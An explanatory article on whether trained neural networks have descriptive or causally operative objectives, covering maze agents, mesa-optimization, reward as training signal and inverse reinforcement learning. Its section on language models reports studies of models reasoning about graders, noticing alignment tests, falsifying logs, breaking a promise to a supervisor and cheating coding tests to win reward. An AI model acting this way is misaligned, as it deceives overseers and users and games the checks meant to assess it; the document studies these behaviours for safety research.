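# Descriptive versus causally operative objectives in trained neural networks

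## What it means to say that a network has an objective

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the program scores well on some task. People often describe the trained network by the goal it seems to pursue: a game-playing network tries to get the coin, or a coding assistant tries to make the tests pass. Such descriptions can predict behaviour very well, even if nothing inside the network corresponds to them. Philosophers disagreed about whether goals need such an internal counterpart before anyone raised the question for modern networks. Daniel Dennett proposed an "intentional stance", in which we attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, while Jerry Fodor and others argued that having a goal requires an internal representation of it. In *Goal Encoding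 in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) start from this dispute and look for such representations in language models.

### The agent in the maze

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained networks to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The network receives a picture of the maze and returns a probability for each possible move. This rule from observation to action is the *policy*. When the mouse reached the cheese, the training process issued a *reward*, a number it used to adjust the network's weights so that successful sequences of moves became more likely. Part of the network also learned a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward was still to come. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the *activations*, the intermediate numbers between picture and move, differ from one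 picture to the next.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and walked to the corner. A related network, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five block, behaved less consistently. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested this network on about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose at some square between the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them.

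This network's *training objective* was the reward for reaching cheese. That describes the training process, so it is true whatever the network ended up computing. A *descriptive objective* is one that an observer fits to the network's moves. "Get the cheese" fits about 71% of those mazes, and a rule that also considers the cheese's distance from the fork and from the corner predicts about 82%. An *operative objective* is one that the network represents and uses when it chooses, so changing the representation would change the moves to match. The moves in those 5,000 mazes do not show whether the network has an operative objective.

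### Two programs, one set of moves

Two hand-written programs could solve the training mazes. The first, the planner, finds the cheese in the picture and writes 0 on its square, 1 on each open square beside it, 2 on their unmarked open neighbours, and so on until it numbers the mouse's square. It then moves the mouse to a neighbouring square with a lower number, and repeats. The second, the table, lists the moves its author recorded by running the planner from every square of every training maze. It looks up the current maze and position and returns the entry, without calculating distances.

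The two programs make identical moves in the training mazes, so an observer cannot tell them apart there. The moves do rule out aimless wandering, and "take the direct path to the cheese" predicts every step. But the observer cannot tell whether anything computed a distance, or whether cheese matters, since "go to the top-right block and take the food there" would produce the same steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two models with identical inputs and outputs can compute in radically different ways, one of them by a brittle shortcut.

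The programs behave differently when the mazes change. Suppose the author indexed the table only by walls and position, and we add a second planner that counts distances from the corner.

| Program | Familiar walls, cheese now at the bottom left | New walls, cheese at the top right |
|---|---|---|
| Table of moves | Walks to the square where the cheese used to lie | Has no entry |
| Planner that counts from the cheese | Walks to the cheese | Walks to the cheese |
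| Planner that counts from the corner | Walks to the corner | Walks to the corner |

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. It compares a similar pair, a maze-solver that runs on good heuristics and one that runs a depth-first search. A commenter objected that the two would behave alike only in the mazes that somebody had considered. For realistic programs the commenter is right. In principle, the table could cover every possible maze, and then only a look inside would distinguish it from the planner. But the game's generator builds mazes with a single route between any two squares, and a grid of seven by seven rooms allows about 2 × 10¹⁹ such mazes. The network that Mini and colleagues studied has 3.5 million weights, too few to store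 an entry for each one. Success in fresh mazes is therefore already evidence against a pure table, though it leaves open what the network does instead.

### Goals that no part of the program states

Trained networks probably fall somewhere between a lookup table and a planner. Suppose the weights of a network that moves a mouse through mazes contain many small tendencies. Cheese up and to the left makes the mouse slightly more likely to move up or left, an open corridor to the right makes it slightly more likely to move right, and a dead end makes it slightly less likely to move that way. Together these tendencies bring the mouse to the cheese in most mazes, but no separate part of the network represents the goal "get the cheese".

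Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses a remark that Dennett heard from a chess programmer about a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Nothing in the program stated this aim, and Cummins describes several ways the behavior could arise. The program might consider its pieces from the lowest-rated upwards and require moves to be so aggressive that, in the opening, only the queen's moves qualify. Or its opening tactics might be weak in a way that good opponents exploit, until only the queen can protect the knights, in which case the opponents' play explains much of the behavior. Cummins compares this to street directions made of lefts, rights and counted intersections, which lead to a particular house only on particular streets. Nobody could work out the address from the directions without using a map or walking the route. The table of moves depends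 on its maze in the same way, since "up, up, right" leads to the cheese in one maze and into a wall in another.

The program might also contain the line "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and carry it out. Cummins denies that this amounts to believing or representing the rule, since a rubber band also carries out "if pulled, stretch". The program has no token of the rule that it could reason from or revise. The same problem partly applies to the planner. It represents where the cheese is, but the instruction to start counting at the cheese, rather than at the exit or the nearest gem, may be only a line of code that it executes.

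Carlsmith (2023), in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, draws a related contrast for advanced AI. A cleanly goal-directed system has something like a slot that holds a goal and an engine that pursues it, so changing the goal in the slot redirects the whole system. In a messy system, goal-directed behavior comes from a tangle of heuristics and impulses that particular situations trigger, and goals are hard to separate from beliefs or skills. Carlsmith treats this as a spectrum, places humans somewhere in the middle, and expects messier systems to be less robust when conditions change.

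### This cheese or any cheese

The *target* is the square the mouse heads for on a particular occasion. The *standing goal* is what stays the same across occasions, such as seeking cheese wherever it lies. A network could represent the target in its activations but have no representation of the standing goal, only weights that turn any marked square into a route. Mini and colleagues found activations that track the cheese's square, and they could partly redirect the mouse by editing them. Such an edit changes where the mouse goes in one maze. Making it seek gems from then on would require changing something else, which might be spread across millions of weights.

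Language models raise the same issue. Sen Sharma and colleagues gave a model programming tasks with several listed steps and found an encoding of the next step, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they transplanted the encoding into a program in another language, the model usually performed the same operation there. This is strong evidence about the model's current sub-goal, but much weaker evidence that the model has any aim beyond the list in its prompt.

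One can describe a standing goal broadly or narrowly. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse is after this cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger, and whether cream cheese would do. They see no general way to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Experiments can answer some of their questions. Langosco and colleagues rewarded one agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted, so "yellow thing" described its goal better than "diagonal line". But such an experiment decides between two descriptions and does not rule out many others. Any claim about a standing goal holds only for the range of changes that someone has tried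 or has reason to extrapolate to.

### Behavioural objective and mesa-objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed terms to distinguish what a system appears to optimize from what it does optimize. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Training algorithms fit this definition, and a trained network may fit it too. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, using *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*. The *base objective* is the criterion by which training selects the network, here the training objective. The *mesa-objective* is the one the network's own search uses. The *behavioural objective* is what the network's behaviour appears to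 optimize, or more exactly, what a perfect method of inferring rewards from behaviour would recover.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the difference with a bottle cap. A human designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap does not search for anything. It still has a behavioural objective, because for any system we can write a function that gives 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. Since every system maximizes a function of this kind, knowing that the cap does so doesn't help us predict its behaviour. In the maze example, the planner has a mesa-objective and the table does not, even though the same behavioural objective fits both in the training mazes.

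By this standard the network of many small tendencies has no mesa-objective either, since nothing in it searches. That may be too strict, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a looser test. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours "by predicting whether they will lead to some favored set of outcomes". The paper's clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models of its present state, the effects of its actions, and reward. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would end, and scores the results. If the reward model has learned a robust representation of desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. Ngo and colleagues allow that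 a single network without separate models might do the same implicitly, in its weights and activations, but they consider it an open question how far existing networks do so.

The definition of an operative objective above has weaker requirements than either paper sets. A mesa-objective would be one kind of operative objective, but a network could also have one if it stored a goal and reacted to it by reflex, without search or prediction.

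The maze agent's failure has a name of its own. *Goal misgeneralization*, as Langosco and colleagues define it, occurs when an agent in a new environment earns little reward because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward. An agent that merely bumps into walls has suffered a failure of capability instead. To make the line exact, they compare two explanations of the path the agent took:

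- an agent pursuing some reward R, with probability p(path | R) averaged over candidate rewards according to their prior plausibility;
- a device following some fixed rule without any goal, with probability p(path | rule) averaged over candidate rules in the same way.

If reward is low and the agent explanation makes the observed paths more probable on average, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. The definition depends only on behaviour, so a policy can meet it without containing any representation of the corner.

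### Information present and information used

An operative objective has to influence the network's choice of action, which makes it hard to find by inspection. If a *probe*, a small model trained to read information out of another network's activations, recovers the cheese's square, then the information is present, but the policy may not use it.

Networks encode a lot of information that they don't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well as on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word representations. When the networks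 started from random ones, accuracy fell to 60 to 63%.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between what probes could decode and what affected the answer in a network that counts objects in pictures. They copied the activations at one object's position from a picture with two objects into the network's run on a picture with one. In the middle layers this changed the answer from one to two, even though probes recovered the count poorly there. In the final layers probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying had no effect. Probe accuracy alone therefore does not show whether a network uses the decoded information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that a probe relies on with those that most affect a model's true-or-false answers, and concludes that many of the probe's features are readouts rather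 than causes of behaviour.

### Kinds of test, and what depends on them

Researchers have five main ways of testing whether an objective is at work:

- In tests of prediction and compression, an observer checks whether "it seeks the cheese" predicts the moves better, or more briefly, than a description without goals.
- In tests of counterfactual behaviour, an experimenter changes what the actions lead to, as psychologists do when they move the water in a rat's maze (an example from *The syntax and semantics of goals (2026)*), and watches whether the actions change to suit.
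- In tests of internal representation, a researcher looks for activations that encode the goal or the expected outcome, usually with a probe.
- In an intervention, the researcher alters those activations and checks whether the behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts.
- In a test of self-report, the researcher asks a language model what it is pursuing and compares the answer with what it does.

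When mazes resemble the training mazes, it makes little practical difference what produces the mouse's moves, because any description that fits its past moves will also predict its next ones. It matters *off-distribution*, in situations that differ in kind from those of training. Someone who knows that the moves come from a planner that counts steps from the cheese can predict the mouse's route in a new maze. If the moves come from a table, the mouse should be expected to fail there, and if they come from a tangle of tendencies, its success will depend on details of the maze. For example, in the network that Mini and colleagues studied, the straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict whether the mouse would go there, even after they controlled for the number of steps.

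The answer also affects what a repair would do. Ngo and colleagues consider a planner with a faulty learned reward model. If engineers improve its predictions of the consequences of actions, it will make fewer mistakes but may pursue the wrong outcome more effectively. Even a correctly identified operative objective supports predictions only while the rest of the system works. For example, a planner that counts steps from the cheese but mistakes yellow gems for cheese will walk to the gem.

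## What the reward does during training and what the trained network computes

Training can use a reward to adjust a network's weights without the trained network computing anything about the reward or about what its designers rewarded.

### One policy-gradient update

Suppose the mouse stands at a fork in the maze. Write s for the picture it receives, a for a move, θ for the network's weights and π(a | s) for the probability the network gives that move. The simplest policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, then works as follows:

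1. The network turns the picture into a score for each direction and the scores into probabilities. Say both scores are 0, so left and right get 50% each. The program draws one at random, and the mouse goes left.
2. The mouse reaches the cheese and the environment issues a reward of 1. Call the total reward that followed the move G, so here G = 1.
3. For each weight, the training program works out how a small change would alter the logarithm of the probability of the move the mouse made. It then adjusts all the weights at once:

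θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here ∇ is the list of slopes, one per weight, and α is a small step size. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats the two scores as the weights. The slope is then +0.5 for the left score and −0.5 for the right one. With α = 0.2, the scores become 0.1 and −0.1, and the probability of going left rises from 50% to 55%. If the mouse had found nothing, G would have been 0 and no weight would have changed.

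Repeating such steps enough times tends to raise the average reward, which is the sum of p(τ) · G(τ) over all possible paths τ. Because ∇p = p · ∇ log p, the slope of the average reward equals the average of G(τ) · ∇ log p(τ), which the program can estimate from the paths the mouse took. The maze's responses to moves do not depend on θ, so the program needs no model of them, which is why the method is called *model-free*.

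G appears only in step 3. At the next fork, the network again turns a picture into scores and the scores into probabilities, using slightly different weights but not the reward. If someone disconnected the reward after training, the mouse would make the same moves.

Most practical methods add a value function. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies the slopes by roughly G minus the reward the value function had predicted, so a move that turned out as expected changes the policy little. The prediction helps assign credit during training, but the policy doesn't need it to choose actions. As *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes, learning a value function can take a lot of compute and be unstable, and a newer algorithm, GRPO, does without one. It compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question.

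The update also does not depend on which of two reasons for a good move was the intended one. Let the network's preference for left be z = w₁ · cheese + w₂ · corner, where each feature is +1 if the thing lies to the left and −1 if it lies to the right, and let the probability of left be 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). After a rewarded move to the left, w₁ changes by α · G · (1 − π(left)) · cheese, and w₂ by the same expression with "corner" in place of "cheese". In the mazes where Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the corner, the two features never differ, so the two weights always change by the same amount. Something other than the reward, such as the network's architecture or its initial weights, must determine which one ends up steering the mouse.

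### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) built on this mechanism to argue more broadly that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that these grooves will mostly concern whatever the agent was dealing with when the reward arrived. Turner was responding to many people's expectation that a sufficiently capable agent trained on reward would come to want reward itself.

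Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. If the robot one day understands that the button causes the updates, Turner thinks that by default it would not seize the button. The updates strengthened computations for recognising and moving trash, because those were running when the trainer pressed the button. Turner calls a robot a *reward optimizer* if it reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. For the robot to become one, computations about reward would have had to run earlier and lead to reward. Turner responds to the question of why such computations would not arise early in training by asking why, if the room is blue, we should not also expect the robot to end up pursuing blue walls.

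The fact that training selects for high reward does not show that the trained network aims at reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly do not aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies it. If the agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy do not show that the network aims at reward either, because they assume an agent that tries everything, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

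A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner also acknowledged that intelligent agents may acquire weaker, secondary values concerning reward, and that training on a broad mix of tasks could strengthen reward-directed computation, because it would help with tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Turner had not tried to analyse the effect of starting from a pretrained language model.

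Turner's essay argues that reward need not figure in the network's computation, which follows from the update rule. It also predicts that reward usually won't be the agent's main aim. This prediction is less certain, because it is a guess about which computations arise in training. Turner's test for a reward optimizer is purely behavioural and explicitly doesn't require the agent to represent reward, so an agent could pass it without having an operative objective concerning reward.

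### Three replies

Some systems do use predicted reward to choose their actions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, contains a network that estimates how a game will end from a given position. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches with that estimate, or with the actual result if the game is over. For each move it considers, it averages the scores of the positions that followed. These averages guide further exploration, and in competitive play the program makes the move it explored most. If someone altered the estimates, it would choose different moves. Turner restricted his claim to exclude such systems, so AlphaZero limits the claim's scope but doesn't refute it. Even AlphaZero's search relies mostly on learned estimates, which can be wrong.

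A reply that does touch model-free methods is that they can train a network which then runs a learning procedure of its own. Take a network with no memory and no input that must choose between two slot machines. If the left one pays during training, it learns "left", and it will go on choosing left after someone freezes the weights and swaps the payouts. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, instead used a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one step to the next, and fed it its previous action and the reward that action had earned. The payout probabilities changed from episode to episode, so no fixed preference could do well. With its weights frozen, the network still tried both machines in a new episode and settled on the better one. In a task with two stages, its choices also took account of how likely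 each first move was to lead to each second stage, which is usually a mark of planning with a model. (A model-free agent for the box-pushing game Sokoban, discussed later, learned to plan too.)

Here reward matters at run time because it is the network's only information about which machine is better. But the outer training determined how the network uses that information. If the outer training had rewarded the network for choosing machines that sent a low number to the reward input, the same architecture could have learned to avoid machines that sent high numbers.

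The last reply, which concerns selection, is the hardest for Turner to answer. Reward does not match success at the task when the grader makes mistakes, for instance when unit tests accept a broken program. A policy that works out what the grader will accept gets more reward in those episodes and need not get less in the others, so over a long run the updates should favour it. Turner can answer that an update only strengthens what the agent sometimes does, and that a mouse in a maze never thinks of a grader. But a language model has read about graders before its reinforcement learning begins, and it then trains on many tasks that may have little in common except being scored. Turner's essay raised both circumstances without resolving them, so whether language models learn to target the grader's approval has to be measured.

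### Roles an objective can have at run time

The cases so far differ in what would happen if someone changed the reward, value or goal while the weights stayed fixed.

| Role at run time | Example | Effect of changing it with the weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | Network with no memory or input that learned "left" | There is nothing to change |
| Value output used only for training | Value estimate in an agent trained with PPO | Overwriting the output leaves the moves as they were |
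| Value consulted during search | AlphaZero | The search favours different moves |
| Reward received as an input | Recurrent network of Wang and colleagues | Later choices change |
| Goal stated in a prompt | Language model told to make the tests pass | A model that follows the instruction does something else |

The second row needs qualifying because the policy and the value output often share most of a network's layers, so training the value output also shapes activations that the policy uses. Overwriting the final value estimate would not change any move, but editing the shared activations might.

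A language model usually fits the last row, and it may also act on a goal that nobody stated. For example, if it infers from a coding task that hidden tests will score its answer, its guess about those tests could influence what it writes, even though the reward never appears in its input.

### Do language models reason about the grader?

*rSIM* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, or word fragment. The reward often arrives only at the end, when a checker accepts or rejects the answer. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers a theory of why such training can still reinforce reasoning that isn't directly rewarded. In this theory, the reasoning changes the state from which the model writes its answer, and so raises the expected reward. Reasoning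 about the checker could raise the expected reward in the same way.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) tracks the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In alignment evaluations, the share of samples in which the model remarked that the scenario looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more often about any kind of scoring or oversight outside the story of the task. This broader category increased in both alignment and capability evaluations, even where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

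This rise does not occur in every training run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that among long agentic coding episodes whose prompts did not mention a grader, most mentioned one from the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate then stayed roughly flat. In alignment-related environments, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. Each point on Anthropic's curve pools a sixth of the run, so a quick early rise would not show, but mentions did not become more common over most of the run.

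Written reasoning is weak evidence about what drives a model's actions, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya acknowledge that they could not determine from it why o3 took misaligned actions. In one scenario, the model increasingly discussed what would be rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended about where it began. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, reasoning about what would be rewarded fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of this training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The drop in such reasoning is also hard to interpret, because the model may have come to act well for better reasons or may have only stopped writing down the old ones.

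Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a search for representations of grading in the model's activations. Researchers used a second network to translate activations into short descriptions and checked the results with probes. In some coding environments, they found frequent signs that the model represented being graded without mentioning it, and these signs became more common over training. The researchers then suppressed this representation by steering with the difference between activations on a phrase about an assistant writing code and activations on similar phrases that mentioned grading. With steering, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. The reward also fell, though the substance of the solutions changed little.

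So the representation influences behaviour, at least in the version Anthropic tested, which differed from the released model. It is not the only influence, because when the researchers rewrote training prompts to look like ordinary use, the same habits declined even though signs of grader awareness fell only modestly. Suppressing a representation is also weaker evidence than redirecting it would be. If the model is trying to satisfy the grader, changing its belief about what the grader rewards should change its behaviour in a predictable way.

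Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran that test. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents according to which OpenAI's grader rewards some feature f, such as double quotes in code, while another authority prefers the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

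gap = rate of f (grader wants f, other wants not-f) − rate of f (grader wants not-f, other wants f)

Naming two opposed authorities matters because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might infer that users also want double quotes and write them to please the users. For most comparisons, the team converted each rate r to log-odds, log(r/(1 − r)), because a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move.

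The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew between early and late checkpoints of o3. Gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better. In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. The difference between the two conditions was about 4.2 in log-odds for the late checkpoint and 0.75 for the early one. The late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents was close to 87%, so the change in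 its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

The method recovered preferences that the researchers had planted in test models, but it partly failed on a model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of four evaluations. The method also picked out a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. That model's gap on one style feature, averaged over three rival authorities, was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

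These results come close to showing an operative objective. In the terms used earlier, "double quotes" or "honesty" is a target, and doing whatever the grader rewards would be the standing goal. The late checkpoint changed its target when its belief about the grader changed, on matters as different as punctuation and promises. The beliefs were false, so the model was following its own idea of the grader rather than the reward that had adjusted its weights. But nobody located that idea inside the network, and fine-tuning on documents alters weights throughout a model and may have changed more than one belief. The evidence on growth comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks.

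*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes a case where one such model met Turner's stricter test by choosing reward over the task. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The team chose that transcript because it was striking. Across the team's evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, the two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader often but hardly "reliably", in 39 to 42% of transcripts.

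The post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* expresses doubt that there is a goal behind such habits. Its author finds it nearly impossible to get one of Anthropic's Opus models to act on an observation that should matter if the model were trying to satisfy the user, or even just to fool a dumb judge. The author thinks this looks more like an urge than the pursuit of a goal. That may well be right about some habits of presentation, and it is compatible with the o3 results, since a model can have fixed habits in one area and adapt to the grader in another.

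If a model does aim at the grader's approval, it may want approval for its own sake or as a means, for example to avoid being retrained. Højmark and colleagues do not say which, because both motives lead to the same choices under supervision. Reading the model's reasoning has not settled the question either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that, in almost any exchange, the model it examines produces layers of speculation about what the testers want it to think, and these can support nearly any interpretation.

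## Fitting an objective to a policy from its behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses the usual direction of training by starting from a policy and looking for a reward that would explain its actions. Researchers often use it to infer what people want from what they do. Applied to a trained network, it gives a descriptive objective in the form of a reward.

### From actions to a reward

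Suppose an agent stands at A. A corridor leads from A through B to C, and a longer detour leads through D and E to C. Entering C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount of 0.9. The corridor is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the best policy takes the corridor.

An observer who doesn't know the reward, but sees the agent take the corridor every time, can search for rewards that make this choice optimal. "Entering C pays 1" is one of them. Early methods worked this way, and picked the reward under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. But agents make mistakes, and a single trip through D would rule out the right reward. The maximum-entropy form of the method allows for mistakes by treating better paths as more probable:

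P(τ | R) = exp(β · R(τ)) / Σ exp(β · R(τ′))

Here τ is a path, R(τ) is its total discounted reward, and the sum runs over all the paths the agent could have taken. The number β is the agent's precision. At β = 0 every path is equally likely, and as β grows the best path takes nearly all the probability. With β = 10 and only the two direct paths to C, the agent takes the corridor about 71% of the time. The observer looks for the reward that makes the recorded paths most probable. (Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which a later section explains, turns this kind of fit into a score.)

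The formula assumes that mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that repeating the same mistake distorts the inference. If our agent never noticed the corridor and takes the detour every day, the fit will assign extra value to D or E.

### Different rewards, same moves

Even an observer who knows that the agent is optimal cannot pin down its reward. A reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour at all. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing either, provided that all paths last equally long. (In the corridor they don't. A bonus of 1 per step would make arriving at C worth 2.8 and wandering about for ever worth 10.)

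Multiplying the reward by a positive number also does not change the best policy. In the maximum-entropy form, a reward of 10 at C with β = 1 gives the same 71% as a reward of 1 with β = 10. The observer therefore cannot separate the size of the reward at C from β, which sets how consistently the agent chooses better-rewarded actions.

A less obvious ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which assigns each place s a number h(s), its potential, and adds 0.9 · h(next place) − h(current place) to the reward for each move. Along any path, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so only the terms for the start and final places remain. If the final potential is 0, the total added is −h(start), which is the same for every path from that start.

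Let the potential be 2 at B and 0 elsewhere. Moving from A to B now gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and moving from B to C gives 1 − 2 = −1. The corridor's return is 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, as before, and the detour's is still 0.81. The best policy hasn't changed, but anyone who read the new rewards as the agent's preferences would conclude that it likes entering B and dislikes going on to C.

Now someone locks the door between A and B. Suppose the observer had recorded rewards by state and action, so that "at A, go towards B" gives a reward of 1.8 whether or not the door opens. An agent that pushes at the door forever receives a total discounted reward of 1.8 + 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.81 × 1.8 + … = 18.

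| Reward fitted to the old behaviour | Push at the locked door for ever | Take the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Entering C pays 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Shaped reward, recorded by state and action | 18 | 0.81 |

Both rewards fitted the old behaviour perfectly, but they now make opposite predictions because the shaping term rewards the attempt rather than the arrival. If the observer recalculated the shaping for a push that leaves the agent at A, it would add 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the two rewards would agree again. However, the observer would need to know which part of the reward is shaping, and the old behaviour doesn't reveal that.

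Watching the agent at the locked door would resolve this ambiguity. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann explain that an observer can resolve such ambiguities by seeing what an optimal agent does in every possible environment.

### Goals traded against mistakes

No such experiment helps once the observer stops assuming that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a pair: a reward R and a *planner* p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees only the result, p(R). For any policy and any reward whatever, some planner connects them, since a planner may ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. For example, all of these pairs produce the agent that walks from A through B to C:

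- a reward of 1 for each move the agent in fact makes and 0 for all others, with a planner that takes the best-paid next move;
- a reward of −1 for each move the agent in fact makes and 0 for all others, with a planner that takes the worst-paid next move;
- a reward of 0 everywhere, with a planner that walks this route regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these pairs, even though they look like cheating. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that yields the policy contains enough information to reconstruct it, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy. Each pair in the list is the policy plus a few extra instructions, which is close to the minimum length. A pair that people would find reasonable, such as "it wants to reach C but tends to overlook corridors",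 also has to separate the agent's aims from its errors, and they expect it to be longer. Reversing the sign of both reward and planner adds almost no length, so the exact opposite of the reasonable reward is about as simple as the reasonable one. The result depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could express any favoured pair in one symbol. Their argument that no sensible language would make the reasonable pair the simplest is only semi-formal.

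They conclude that the observer must add assumptions about the planner or the reward, because these assumptions cannot come from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions, for instance when they interpret a chess player's blunder as a mistake rather than a wish to lose.

This ambiguity hardly matters for predicting the moves of an unchanged trained network, since all the pairs predict the same moves, but it does matter when somebody changes the planner. Given more time to search, an agent whose objective was C and which had overlooked the corridor would start using it, while an agent whose objective favoured the detour would not. The theorem also assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. A researcher who can inspect the network's internals has another source of evidence about the planner, which is the main reason to look for objectives inside networks.

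Some researchers state their assumptions about the planner and fit it together with the goal. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had three language models play games in which private gain conflicts with a shared good. Their utility function has weights for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They estimate these weights together with how noisily the model chooses, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random. A small contribution to the common pot could mean that the model gives little weight to its partner's payoff or that it didn't think about later rounds, and the estimates reflect that uncertainty. They also told each model what rule its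 partner would follow, so that wrong guesses about the partner would not be mistaken for preferences.

Abels and colleagues found that an objective fitted to a model's play in one game kept some predictive value in the others. Preferences fitted to 15 separate choice tasks (ten established and five of the team's own), such as dividing money or paying to retire carbon permits, carried over less well and did not consistently predict how the same models played.

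### Rewards recovered from language models

A fair test of reward recovery requires knowing the reward used in training. To set up such a test, Patel, Bou and colleagues (*Learning from Failures*, 2025) trained small language models to write less toxic text, using a published toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then gave the original and detoxified versions of each model the same provocative prompts and paired the completions, always labelling the detoxified model's text as preferred. This produced 20,000 pairs per model family.

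The task is to find a function R that scores the preferred text higher than the other text. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the maximum-entropy version treats 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) as the probability of preferring the first text, and adjusts R to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. Patel and colleagues added training on failures, meaning pairs that the current R ranks wrongly or nearly ties. One variant uses toxicity labels to help find failures, and another uses no labels and picks the pairs where Δ is small or negative.

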